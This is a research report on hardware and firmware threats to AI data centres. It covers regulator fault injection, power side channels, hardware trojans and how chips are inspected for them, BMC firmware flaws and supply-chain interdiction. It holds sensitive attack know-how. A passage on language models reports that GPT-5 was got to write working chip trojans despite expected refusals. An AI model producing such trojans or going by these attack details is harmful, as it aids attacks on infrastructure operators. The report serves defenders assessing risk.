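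Faults aimed at a neural network's most sensitive calculations do much more harm than random ones. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) set unsafe combinations of voltage and clock speed on three consumer NVIDIA GPUs running four small image-recognition networks. Random faults lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Faults timed to hit the most sensitive calculations lowered it by 64.5 points on average, from a starting level above 97%. The researchers found those calculations using the network's gradients, which measure how much each value affects the result, so an attacker would need a copy of the model or a similar one.

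*SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault attacks, notes that lowering the supply voltage affects the entire chip, which makes precise faults difficult. A GPU runs thousands of calculations in parallel, and the same dip would affect all of them. The regulator's speed also limits precision. Murdock and colleagues cite a regulator whose output can change by at most 80 millivolts per microsecond, so lowering it by 100 millivolts would take at least 1.25 microseconds, or 2,500 cycles of a 2-gigahertz clock. Newer accelerator regulators may be faster, but the capacitors that keep the voltage steady also resist sharp dips.

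An attacker could cause random failures more easily than choose a model's answers, but those failures could still be expensive. The many GPUs training a large model repeatedly combine their results, so if a damaged exponent produced one very large wrong value, it could spread to the others. The operator might restart the run several times before suspecting the power supply. The experiments on small image networks show little about how often this would happen.

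Neither *Lightning* nor *Faults That Fortify* used a data-centre accelerator, and no work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have caused errors in one through its regulator. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), some GPU vendors have disabled the software controls that earlier attacks relied on. This closes the route that Qiu and colleagues used, but an attacker who had tampered with the controller itself would not need the GPU's software.

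The most serious possibility is that a tampered controller could help defeat a chip's security checks. Chen and Oswald cite a 2021 attack on AMD server processors in which researchers with physical access disturbed the voltage of the small security processor inside the chip, loaded their own firmware onto it, and extracted memory encryption keys and secrets that AMD's attestation depends on. GPUs also have security processors, and a tampered controller could try to disturb one at the moment it checks a firmware signature. Someone would also have to supply the malicious firmware, probably through the BMC or the host. The two together might expose a model's weights, which tampering with the regulator alone would not do.

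### Reading the workload from its power use

A controller has to measure current to operate, and those measurements also record how hard the processor is working. Infineon's new controllers have an oscilloscope-like function and a "black box" recorder, both meant for finding faults.

Such records can reveal what kind of work a GPU is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded the current as it ran 17 openly available language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the GPU's power use drops briefly when it updates the model's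 weights.

They recorded 10 million samples a second but found most of the useful signal below 20 kilohertz. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second. A regulator's controller must react to changes in load much faster than that, so it could probably collect the same information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that detected training from the GPU's own power and activity readings, taken only once a second, as long as the operator did not try to hide the training.

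Power readings can leak more specific details as well. *Energon* (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature readings, without special privileges, to identify the family and main dimensions of transformer models, the type behind most language models. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, covers similar attacks on cloud GPUs. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tries to recover private content held by a known model by averaging an NVIDIA A100's power readings over repeated calculations. It also says that NVIDIA responded to *Energon* by recommending that operators disable these readings on GPUs shared by several customers or used for confidential computing. Disabling them stops other customers from reading them in software, but the regulator still measures the current.

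Recovering a model's weights through a regulator would be much harder. *Kraken* (2026) infers model parameters from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, using a detailed model of how groups of 32 threads run in step. A regulator measures only the chip's total current, smoothed by capacitors. At 39,000 twelve-bit samples a second, recording a terabyte would take more than six months, even on the unrealistic assumption that every bit recorded was a bit of the model.

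An attacker would also have to get the recording out of the server. The controller has no network link, and on PMBus it normally sends data only when another chip requests it. A tampered controller could hide data in its replies, but the attacker would still need control of the BMC or another chip that reads them. An attacker who already controls the BMC can often read the genuine measurements directly, so a trojan would add little.

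As with retimers, false readings may be more useful to an attacker. A tampered controller could report a normal voltage while supplying a dangerous one. Gargiulo and Kulp, who are interested in checking whether AI companies keep to agreements about training, recommend a probe that belongs to the inspector because an operator could forge the GPU's readings. A regulator's readings could also be forged.

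### Makers, factories and second sources

There don't seem to be reliable public figures for each maker's share of the regulators in AI servers. The research firm Gartner called Infineon "the company to beat" in power chips for AI data centres in May 2026, according to *Infineon named as the Company to Beat* (Electronica Azi, 2026), a reprint of Infineon's announcement that gives no percentage. *Infineon joins NVIDIA’s MGX AI Factory ecosystem* (Semiconductor Today, 2026) reports that Infineon also joined NVIDIA's programme for rack designs that month and works with NVIDIA on power delivery "from the grid to the processor core".

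Monolithic Power Systems (MPS) made 25% of its 2025 revenue from servers, workstations and AI systems. It names ten main competitors across all its products, including Infineon, Renesas, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and onsemi, but far fewer compete at the currents that accelerators need. Michael Hsing, the founder and chief executive of MPS, said in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that only a few companies could meet the demands of GPU power, and that MPS did not want to be the dominant one.

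Support chips are commonly described as mature-node parts from other factories, and regulators fit that description better than BMCs or current PCIe chips do. Hsing said that MPS's manufacturing process was around 60 nanometres and that the company was moving to 40, which still counts as a mature node. Regulators use these older processes because a power stage has to withstand more than 12 volts and carry tens of amperes, whereas the tiny transistors in a GPU would break down at a few volts. Power chips also gain much less than processors from smaller features, so makers have little reason to pay for an advanced process.

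MPS's chips are probably made in different factories from NVIDIA's GPUs, though this is hard to prove because MPS does not name the foundries it uses. It owns none itself. According to its annual report for 2025, it develops its own manufacturing process and installs it on equipment at foundries in China, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore. One of them could be TSMC, but as with ASPEED's newest BMC, the production lines would differ from those for NVIDIA's GPUs.

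Infineon and Renesas own factories and also buy wafers from foundries. Infineon's announcement of its new controllers doesn't name the manufacturing process or the plant. A digital controller contains more logic than a power stage and doesn't have to carry the heavy current, so its maker could use a newer process and a different foundry. Evidence about power stages therefore doesn't show where the controller is made, and MPS's figure of 60 nanometres may not apply to every chip it sells.

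Tracing a regulator from wafer to server is no easier than tracing a BMC, because several companies handle it along the way. MPS uses test sites in five places, the largest in Chengdu, China, and independent companies in four places package the chips. Distributors and resellers then sell most of them, and three distributors accounted for 54% of the company's revenue in 2025. MPS says its products typically have a life cycle of more than ten years, so a flaw or trojan in one design could be in several generations of servers.

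No one seems to publish how often board designs have a second source, meaning another maker's part that fits in the same place. Power stages are easier to replace than controllers, since several companies sell similar ones and they need little more than pulses from the controller. Replacing a controller requires new settings and tests, and possibly a new board layout. MPS reports that its customers are moving from separate chips to complete power modules, which could make it harder to change suppliers later if other makers' modules differ in shape or pin layout.

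In the ASRock experiment, Chen and Oswald could not set a precise voltage because the controller came from a different maker, and those commands differ between companies. They could still switch the regulator off, because the commands for that are part of the PMBus standard. An operator that buys controllers from two makers would limit the reach of a trojan in either design. The experiment suggests it would gain less protection against an attacker who has access to PMBus and only wants to shut servers down.

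## How hard it is to hide a malicious circuit in a chip, and to find it

Researchers have studied both how to hide a trojan, or malicious circuit, in a chip and how to find one, mostly on 28 to 90 nanometre processes. Their results suggest that one person at a foundry could add a small trojan to a finished design in a few hours, after finding the right spot. Inspectors with the design files and an electron microscope would catch most such changes on the older processes, but the companies that buy support chips don't have those files.

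### Trojans that researchers have built

Chipmakers control how silicon conducts by adding traces of other elements, called dopants. A different dopant in the same spot changes how a transistor behaves but not its shape or the wiring above it. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) used this effect to design trojans that add no circuitry.

One of their examples was the random number generator design in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which software can use to create secret keys. In the altered version, the output depended on only 32 random bits. An attacker who knew about the change would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, a small job for a modern computer. The output still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness, and the circuit passed its built-in self-test. In another example, the researchers changed how much power two logic gates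 in an encryption circuit used. The circuit's answers stayed correct, so checking them could not expose the change, but an attacker who measured the chip's power use could recover the key. The researchers altered designs and did not manufacture an altered Intel chip.

A dopant trojan can be found with an electron microscope, although Becker and colleagues expected dopant changes to be extremely difficult to see. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that the microscope can tell the dopant types apart. An inspector has to strip the chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, and photographing that layer takes up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

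Dopant trojans can only alter existing circuits, so it is hard to give them a sophisticated trigger. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) added a tiny circuit with a well-hidden trigger to an open-source processor and had the chip made at 65 nanometres. The trigger is analog, meaning it responds to a gradually changing electrical charge instead of ones and zeros. An attacker who knows the trigger can write a program that builds up this charge through a rare pattern of activity, and the trojan then gives that program full control of the processor.

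The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area and worked in all ten chips the team tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it. Measuring power would not have revealed it either, because the team calculated that it used at most half a microwatt, while their power measurements varied by about 3 microwatts from run to run.

Yang and colleagues also doubted that anyone would spot one extra gate among 100,000 by eye. A cell-by-cell comparison with the true design files should do better, because it would show a working circuit where the design has only filler. The experiment's weakness is that the same people designed and attacked the chip, so they already knew which wires mattered.

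Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, tested an attack closer to what a foundry employee could do with only the finished layout. To each of the four encryption circuits on a 65-nanometre test chip, they added a trojan that leaks the secret key through small changes in power use. The trojans fitted even though the researchers had deliberately chosen the most crowded versions of the circuits. Inserting them with standard design software took 1 hour and 11 minutes, and the attack succeeded on all 25 chips tested.

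That time excludes finding the right part of the layout, which Perez and Pagliarini did not estimate because they thought it depended too much on the attacker's skill. They assumed that an attacker could recognise a common encryption circuit by its regular structure. The payload also suits a smart card better than a server. The leak changed the chip's current by between a few and about 60 microamperes. On a board carrying hundreds of amperes, an attacker could not pick out that change without probes close to the chip. The experiment is good evidence that a malicious circuit can be inserted quickly, but weaker evidence that it would be useful in a data centre.

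Dorschel and colleagues, who studied look-alike standard cells, needed even smaller changes. They made a small processor treat every program as fully privileged by swapping two cells in its 28-nanometre layout or three in its 65-nanometre layout. They did not manufacture either version. The trojan had no trigger and was always active, so a test that tried to read protected memory would expose it immediately.

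### Comparing a chip with its design

The most informative public test of chip inspection is *Red team vs. blue team* (2023), by Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues. Moos had designed chips at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their true design files. The team could not add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. This gave the searchers the same problem, which was to find a few differences between a chip and its design without knowing where they were.

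*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test in which researchers etched and ground chips down, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare each standard cell with the design. They found 37 of 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

Dorschel and colleagues later published counts for each chip for the 24 changes in which one cell had replaced another. They also tried a new method on the same images. The table gives their figures for both methods.

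| Process | Found, 2023 method | Missed, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Found, 2026 method | Missed, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 0 | 91 |

All three misses in the 2023 study were at 28 nanometres, so the team must have found all of the other 16 changes. But six swaps per chip is a small test, because a method that caught only 61% of swaps would still find all six about one time in twenty.

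The 2026 method uses vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers, which show up as bright dots. It averages 50 examples of each type of cell to get a reference pattern, then checks whether each cell on the chip fits the pattern for its type better than any other. It gave too many false alarms at 65 nanometres because bright blemishes in those images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

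False alarms matter because a person has to check them. The 2023 rate was about one in 3,000 cells, so a chip with 30 million cells would produce about 10,000. The computing is less of a burden. For the 28-nanometre chip, an ordinary laptop needed about a day, and an analyst spent two to four hours on review. Those times exclude preparing and photographing the chip.

A careful attacker might still evade the method despite its perfect score on these 24 swaps, because Puschner's team had not chosen replacements that looked as similar as possible. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cells that had the same width but did different jobs. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs had identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. The 65-nanometre library had none, although its closest pair scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. Sharper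 images of the same layer would not help with the identical pairs, because their vias do not differ.

Chip designers can avoid this problem by leaving certain cells out of the design. When Dorschel and colleagues laid out their 28-nanometre processor again without the nine types of cell in the identical pairs, its area increased by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still swap in one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. A server buyer can't make this choice for a chip that someone else designed.

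Comparing a chip with its design files requires the designer to share the files or do the inspection itself, because the buyer doesn't have them. If the trojan was added during design, the files contain it too, and the chip will match them. A buyer can instead compare several chips with one another. This reveals tampering if the sample includes both altered and unaltered chips, but not if every chip has the same trojan.

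Inspecting chips for malicious circuits without destroying them is not yet practical. X-ray imaging can show enough detail but has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Infrared imaging is simpler but has limited resolution.

### Whether an older process helps the attacker

Older processes do have some advantages for an attacker. Their masks cost less, which would help someone making a small run of altered chips alongside the unaltered ones. However, an insider who edits the layout before the masks are made needs no extra masks on any process. More foundries can also make chips on older processes, so an attacker has more plants to target.

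Becker and colleagues thought that working out the victim's design would probably be an attacker's limiting factor in practice. A regulator controller has a simpler layout than a BMC, so an attacker should need less time to understand it, but it is also easier to inspect.

Spare area is a weak reason to think older chips are easier to tamper with, because new chips have gaps too. Perez and Pagliarini put a typical layout at 50% to 60% full. They thought designers would have to fill more than 95% of a chip to keep trojans out, which would be very hard at newer nodes and could slow the chip down. Even a small chip has room for a small trojan. The trigger circuit in A2 measured about 6.4 by 2 micrometres, roughly one 80,000th of the area of a chip one millimetre square. Lack of room would only hinder a larger trojan, such as one that had to store data.

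Chips with larger features are easier to inspect. Photographing the same area at the same level of detail relative to feature size takes about ten times as many images at 28 nanometres as at 90, because the number of images grows with the square of the reduction in size. Dirt is also a bigger problem on smaller features, and Puschner said that a speck of dust on the 28-nanometre chip could hide a whole row of cells.

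The cells also look more alike at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries but 0.5 at 28 nanometres. They expect the trend to continue at smaller sizes. The evidence for a trend is thin, because the scores barely changed between 90 and 40 nanometres and the jump at 28 comes from a single library, so another company's 28-nanometre cells might be easier to tell apart.

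Long product lives give inspectors more chances to find a trojan, because a laboratory can examine the same part year after year and has to analyse a cell library only once. An attacker also benefits, because the trojan stays in use for longer. A foundry may make new masks during a product's life, so a clean result from an early batch doesn't cover later ones.

An older process does not clearly make a trojan easier to insert, and it makes one somewhat easier to find. The better reason to worry about support chips is that few customers examine them closely, probably more because of their price and their reputation as routine parts than because of the process, though no study seems to have measured this.

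### What a sample can find

An operator that dissects chips can examine only a few of them. If a fraction $p$ of the chips is bad, the chance that $n$ random samples are all good is $(1-p)^n$. As in the earlier example, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the chips are bad and the laboratory examines 100, the chance that at least one bad chip is in the sample is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The table shows how quickly that chance falls when an attacker alters fewer chips.

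| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.02% (20 in 100,000) | 2% | About 15,000 |

The obstacle is laboratory time. At two days per chip, one laboratory would need more than a year and a half to examine 299 BMCs. The chips would cost under \$6,000 at ASPEED's average price.

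Buyers who inspect their own deliveries are better placed to catch a targeted attack than the maker is. Suppose a factory makes a million chips, 1,000 of them are bad, and all the bad ones go to a customer that buys 10,000. Only 0.1% of the maker's output is bad, so the maker will probably find nothing. But 10% of the customer's chips are bad, so the customer needs to sample only 29 for a 95% chance of picking at least one bad chip. An attacker could respond by altering just a few of the customer's chips, perhaps those in servers with a particular job.

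The formula assumes that the laboratory never misses a bad chip. If it catches each bad chip independently with probability $q$, the chance of finding at least one becomes $1-(1-pq)^n$. If every chip is altered and $q$ is one half, ten samples still give a 99.9% chance.

Inspecting more chips can reveal a change that dust hid on the first one, because dust falls in different places on each sample. But misses are often not independent. If two cells look identical under the inspection method, inspectors will miss a swap between them on every chip. Sampling works well when every chip has the change and the method can detect it.

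### Language models that write trojans

Recent work on AI focuses on the design stage, when a chip still exists as code. In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to add trojans to the code of five designs, including a processor and an encryption circuit. A person chose the type of weakness and the signal to attack, and the model wrote the change. Every altered design compiled, and every trojan worked when triggered. Large-scale random simulation exposed none of them, but that test is easy for any trojan with a rare trigger to pass.

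In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They used four language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to generate trojans, and checked the results with a neural network that analyses how data flows through a circuit. When this detector caught a trojan, the language model had up to four more attempts. Up to 68.75% of the trojans evaded detection. The researchers then built a better detector, which caught 60% of the hardest examples, where the earlier one had caught none.

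Sreekumar and colleagues used the older GPT-4 because they expected GPT-5 to refuse, but Thangellamudi and colleagues later got GPT-5 to do similar work, so chip companies can't count on a model's refusals to stop an insider. Both teams used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models can probably do better.

These tools reduce the skill an attacker needs but don't provide access to a company's design files. They would most help someone who already has access, such as an engineer at a vendor of licensed blocks. Neither study covered a foundry employee who has only a finished layout.

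Puschner's team expected machine learning to find the three changes they had missed at 28 nanometres, but Dorschel and colleagues found all three with conventional statistics. Other groups have trained neural networks to locate cells and vias in microscope images, which could reduce the work of checking false alarms. Even with better software, inspectors would still need the design files and would have to dissect a chip.

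### Applying the results to support chips

The experiments on processors apply best to BMCs, because a BMC contains processor cores. A few altered cells could let an intruder with a limited account on the BMC take full control of it, and a weakened random number generator could expose the keys that protect administrators' connections. The intruder would still need a way to reach the BMC.

Inspecting a BMC would be harder than inspecting most of the chips in these studies. ASPEED's AST2600 is made at 28 nanometres, the hardest node in the 2023 study, and its 12-nanometre successor is outside the range that either method has covered. It is uncertain how closely the AST2600 resembles the test chip, because the published images don't show whose cell library the test chip uses. The insertion results may also overstate how easy a BMC would be to alter, because the attacked processors were small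 open-source designs. A foundry employee with a BMC's layout would have to find a few important cells in a much larger chip that someone else had designed.

AI-assisted tampering with design code is also relevant to BMCs. One of the designs in *CITADEL* was a small system chip with serial ports, timers and general-purpose connections, the kinds of blocks a BMC contains.

There is much less evidence for retimers. Broadcom and Marvell make their PCIe 6 retimers at 5 nanometres, and none of these insertion or detection studies used a process smaller than 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect their method to work at smaller sizes as long as vias remain distinct, but nobody has shown that on a retimer. Retimers also depend heavily on analog circuits. Engineers usually draw these by hand instead of building them from standard cells, so a cell-by-cell comparison would cover only part of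 the chip.

How hard a trojan is to hide would depend on its purpose. A circuit that shut down the link on a rare signal could be as small as the one in A2. A circuit that selected and altered packets at the link's full speed would need far more logic, which would give an inspector more to find.

The evidence seems to apply best to regulator controllers. Monolithic Power Systems uses processes close to those of the 65- and 40-nanometre chips on which both inspection methods found every swap. Yang and colleagues, and Perez and Pagliarini, also built their working trojans at 65 nanometres, so both inserting and detecting a trojan are realistic at this feature size. Regulator controllers are also smaller than BMCs, so an inspector would need fewer images.

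But the similarity in size may be misleading. The test chips used ordinary processes for digital logic, while Monolithic Power Systems develops its own process for power chips. A controller also contains analog circuits that measure its output, and a small change to them could shift the voltage without changing any standard cell. *LATENT* (2025) used language models to insert trojans in analog circuits, so AI-assisted tampering is not limited to digital code. A controller may also store its limits as settings in memory, and images of its cells would not show whether someone had changed those settings.

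The company uses several foundries, which also complicates sampling. A clean chip from one plant is weak evidence about chips from another, so an operator would need to know which plant made each controller to choose a useful sample.

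## Firmware and circuit boards as easier routes than silicon

To hide a circuit in a BMC, an attacker needs access to the chip's design or factory, and then has to wait for the altered chips to reach servers, which would have taken more than a year for ASPEED's AST2700. An attacker who finds a firmware flaw in a BMC already in service can exploit it immediately, so most attackers would have little reason to tamper with the silicon.

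### An audit of 282 firmware versions

The best evidence of how easy the firmware route has become is an audit that Moore, founder of the network security company runZero, presented in August 2026. He collected 282 versions of management firmware from 40 vendors. For 33 of those vendors, he could unpack a complete file system with standard tools and no secret keys. He then converted programs back into readable code, ran some in emulators and tested the results on nine physical servers from two makers.

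The audit produced 123 confirmed findings, including some in devices other than BMCs, such as Lantronix serial consoles. Moore rated 9 critical and 14 high. Most of the findings are useful only to someone who already has a login, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, took an attacker from no login to administrator.

Those few serious flaws greatly increased the number of devices that an attacker could enter without a password. Moore scanned the public internet and also used a sample of devices inside companies that Network World describes as runZero's customers.

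| Measure | Public internet | Corporate sample |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open without a password through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a password once the new findings count | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gave a hashed password to anyone who asked | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The rise from the second row to the third came from Moore's work, which revealed flaws already in the devices. His DEF CON slides give a smaller rise, from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% inside companies, because they also count default and weak passwords.

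The internet figure of 22.9% probably understates the problem because more than a fifth of the devices that answered were decoys set up by security researchers to attract attackers. Moore's scanner recognised and skipped them but left them in the total. Without them, the share rises to about 29%, almost the same as in the corporate sample.

The hashed passwords in the last row come from IPMI, an older standard for managing servers over a network. Handing out these hashes is part of the standard, so vendors cannot simply patch the flaw. Operators can turn IPMI off and use its newer replacement, Redfish, or set passwords too long to guess. Moore recommends both, and also putting each BMC on its own network segment where possible. In the summer of 2026, the security firm Lava found nearly 37,000 internet-facing systems running IPMI, some of them AI and GPU servers. It recovered passwords from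 more than 30% of the hashes it collected, according to Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*.

Neither of Moore's samples measures AI data centres. A large AI developer is unlikely to put its BMCs on the internet, and runZero's customers may not resemble large AI developers. Still, Network World reports that some of the affected devices manage a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and have a web login with no password.

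### From the controller to the host

Moore divides an attack into stages in which the attacker opens a session on the BMC, becomes an administrator, runs code there, installs altered firmware and takes control of the host. In his words, "firmware is tough, host more-so". He demonstrated access to host memory on HPE's iLO4 but was still working on the same step for ASPEED's chips.

Network World quotes a much stronger claim from his talk, that on most devices with IPMI an attacker can now go from no access to control of the host's operating system. That claim seems to describe an attacker who restarts the host and takes over its start-up, which an operator may notice, while the more cautious summary seems to describe reading a running host's memory, which is harder to notice.

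Signature checks in the BMC make it difficult to install altered firmware, but they often have gaps. According to TechSpot, Moore found that an administrator could install a lasting implant, or replace the keys that verify firmware, on some controllers from Supermicro, H3C and Dell. In January 2026 the security company Binarly announced two more Supermicro flaws that let an attacker install malicious firmware.

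Moore also found a way to avoid the firmware check. One vendor's BMCs accept a backup of their settings without verifying who made it, and an altered backup can make the BMC run an intruder's code each time it starts. The change stays in place after a reset, and an operator who compared only the firmware with a clean copy would miss it.

### What language models changed

Moore used about 38 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, in one month of research. Most were earlier material that the models reread. Half of the total went to measurement, such as working out how many devices each flaw affected, and only 6% to developing attacks.

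He also gave eight models the same part of the iLO4 firmware and checked their answers line by line. All eight found the same six of the 12 problems he tracked, but only one model found each of the two hardest. Some models exaggerated a problem or described a safety check that did not exist. Moore treated agreement between models as a way to filter out false reports, but a strict version of that rule would have discarded the two hardest problems.

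The project still required a lot of human work. Moore's records include 396 write-ups of failed experiments, and he rated the severity of each finding by hand. Even so, one researcher with a few collaborators covered 40 vendors within weeks.

Language models probably help attackers more with firmware than with silicon. In the studies where models wrote trojans for chip designs, they still needed someone with access to the design files. Firmware doesn't have that barrier, because vendors publish updates for customers to download. Vendors can use the same models to find the flaws first, but fixes take time to reach servers. Network World described the flaws as largely unpatched in August.

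Shared code makes the delay worse because each company that uses it has to adapt and release its own fix. Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC in September 2026, and Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField cards and the BMCs of several large cloud companies all use OpenBMC code. An operator with NVIDIA racks may need new firmware for the BMC on every BlueField card.

Researchers at Anthropic and Google found a flaw that poses the same problem on a larger scale in EDK II, a shared codebase for the firmware that starts the host. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reports that the researchers had planned to keep the flaw private until January 2027. AMI published a fix early, which gave attackers a description of the flaw before most server makers had patched it. TechRadar knew of no attacks that used it.

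### Attacks on BMCs in practice

In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported a rootkit, malicious software that hides itself, in the firmware of HPE's iLO4. It named the rootkit iLOBleed. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, attackers had used it to erase servers at Iranian organisations. Security Affairs reports that they had been using it since 2020.

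iLOBleed also defended itself against updates. Hulshof, in *DIVD-2021-00039*, a notice from a Dutch vulnerability institute, explains that it showed administrators a fake upgrade in the web interface while blocking the real one. The attackers had not copied the latest version of that interface, so an attentive administrator might have noticed the old design.

The source of the infections is less certain. HPE (2022) linked iLOBleed to a flaw it had disclosed and patched in 2017, so an operator with current firmware should have been safe. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that the attackers are unknown and that the rootkit's sophistication suggests a state-backed group. Amnpardaz did not name the victims, so the only account of the damage is its own.

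The other well-documented case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw the security company Eclypsium found in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. It scored 10 out of 10 for severity. An attacker who could reach the BMC's web interface could become an administrator by forging one value in a request. AMI released a fix in March 2025, and SecurityWeek lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo among the affected server makers.

On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. On the podcast *BTS #54* (2025), Eclypsium's staff said they had searched the catalogue and found no earlier BMC entry. They did not know who the attackers were or what they had done after getting in.

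This was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, but attackers had exploited others before it. Moore's history of the field includes a widely exploited iLO flaw from 2017 and a ransomware group that broke in through BMCs in 2018. Eclypsium's Vlad Babkin suggested that the catalogue had no BMC flaw until 2025 either because careful operators keep BMCs on separate networks and earlier flaws took more skill to exploit, or because attackers had been exploiting BMCs for years and nobody had looked.

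Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but it explains in detail why patching is difficult. Server makers modify MegaRAC and give it their own version numbers, so an operator cannot always tell from the number whether a server has the fix. Babkin said the only certain test was to try the attack. Some older servers will never receive a fix.

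Eclypsium also warned that someone who reaches one BMC from an administrator's computer can probably reach all of them, and could switch off an entire data centre. A hardware trojan in every BMC would have a similar reach, but the attacker would still need a way to activate it.

### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that operatives from a unit of the Chinese army had added a chip little bigger than a grain of rice to Supermicro's server circuit boards during manufacture. The chip was supposedly connected to the BMC. According to Bloomberg, Apple and Amazon had both found such chips, and the tampering had affected almost 30 companies. It cited 17 anonymous sources who had confirmed parts of the story.

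The companies denied it in unusually direct terms. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said, "This did not happen." Amazon's head of security said the company had never found malicious chips in Supermicro boards or taken part in any government investigation of them. Supermicro's chief executive also rejected the claims. The US Director of National Intelligence had seen no evidence of the tampering, and the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Canadian and British cybersecurity agencies said they were unaware of it.

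Bloomberg stood by its story and in February 2021 published a second report, which alleged a longer history of tampering with Supermicro products, including altered firmware as well as added chips. Supermicro denied that report too. No one has publicly produced a tampered board in the eight years since the first report.

Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, was one of several specialists who examined whether the attack could work. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, he identified the board in Bloomberg's illustration and found that the supposed chip sat between the BMC and the flash memory that probably held the BMC's firmware. A fairly simple chip there could make the BMC load different firmware over the network. Because the chip would change the data after it left the flash memory, the attack could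 survive firmware updates. Markettos concluded that the story seemed to "pass the sniff test", but that there were few facts and much supposition.

Wood (2018), writing for the security consultancy NCC Group in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, likewise thought the attack was possible but did not know whether it had happened. Wood pointed out that it would be easier to alter the firmware or install an old version with known flaws, which would look like carelessness if found. The advantage of an added chip is that an auditor who removed the flash memory and compared its contents with a clean copy would catch altered firmware but not the chip. Wood also thought that companies such as Apple and Amazon would have noticed a BMC contacting an unknown computer, although an implant could stay silent until someone activated it.

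Trammell Hudson built an implant, described in *Modchips of the State* (2018), that altered data on its way from the flash memory to the BMC through a single connection and ran his own code while the BMC was starting. It worked about half the time in an emulator but only about once in 80 attempts on real hardware, and it was larger than the part it would have to imitate. Hudson regarded both as engineering problems that a well-funded team could solve. That seems reasonable for the size, but the reliability is harder to judge from one person's prototype.

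Hudson was more doubtful about tampering at the factory. Board makers scan each layer and test its connections, so someone would have to corrupt those checks as well. A factory that makes standard boards also doesn't know where each one will go, so tampered boards could reach customers who might discover them.

These assessments agree that the attack was possible, and Bloomberg's critics mostly did not dispute that. The case against the story is that nobody has publicly shown a tampered board, which somebody should have done by now if almost 30 companies had received them. The allegation remains unproven, and its claimed scale is improbable on the public evidence.

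### Interception and substitution

There is much better evidence of tampering after manufacture. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe how a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted shipments of equipment such as Cisco switches, installed implants, resealed the packages and sent them on. A leaked NSA catalogue includes GODSURGE, a hardware implant for Dell servers, and DEITYBOUNCE, a firmware implant. The agency evidently chose hardware or firmware depending on the job.

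Hudson explains that a spy agency would prefer to do this in transit because the implant reaches only the intended target and, if someone finds it, could have got there in many ways. The method is hard to scale, since an attacker would have to open each compute tray and close it without leaving traces, but a single altered tray may be enough to steal a model's weights.

An assembler could also replace a genuine chip with a counterfeit, without access to the real chip's foundry. One company told Hudson that factories were certain to use cheap salvaged parts if nobody supervised them. He also describes counterfeit serial chips that have the same markings as the originals but a completely different design inside, which an X-ray might not reveal. A convincing copy of a BMC would be very hard to make because it has to run the server maker's firmware, but a simple part such as a power stage would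 be much easier to copy.

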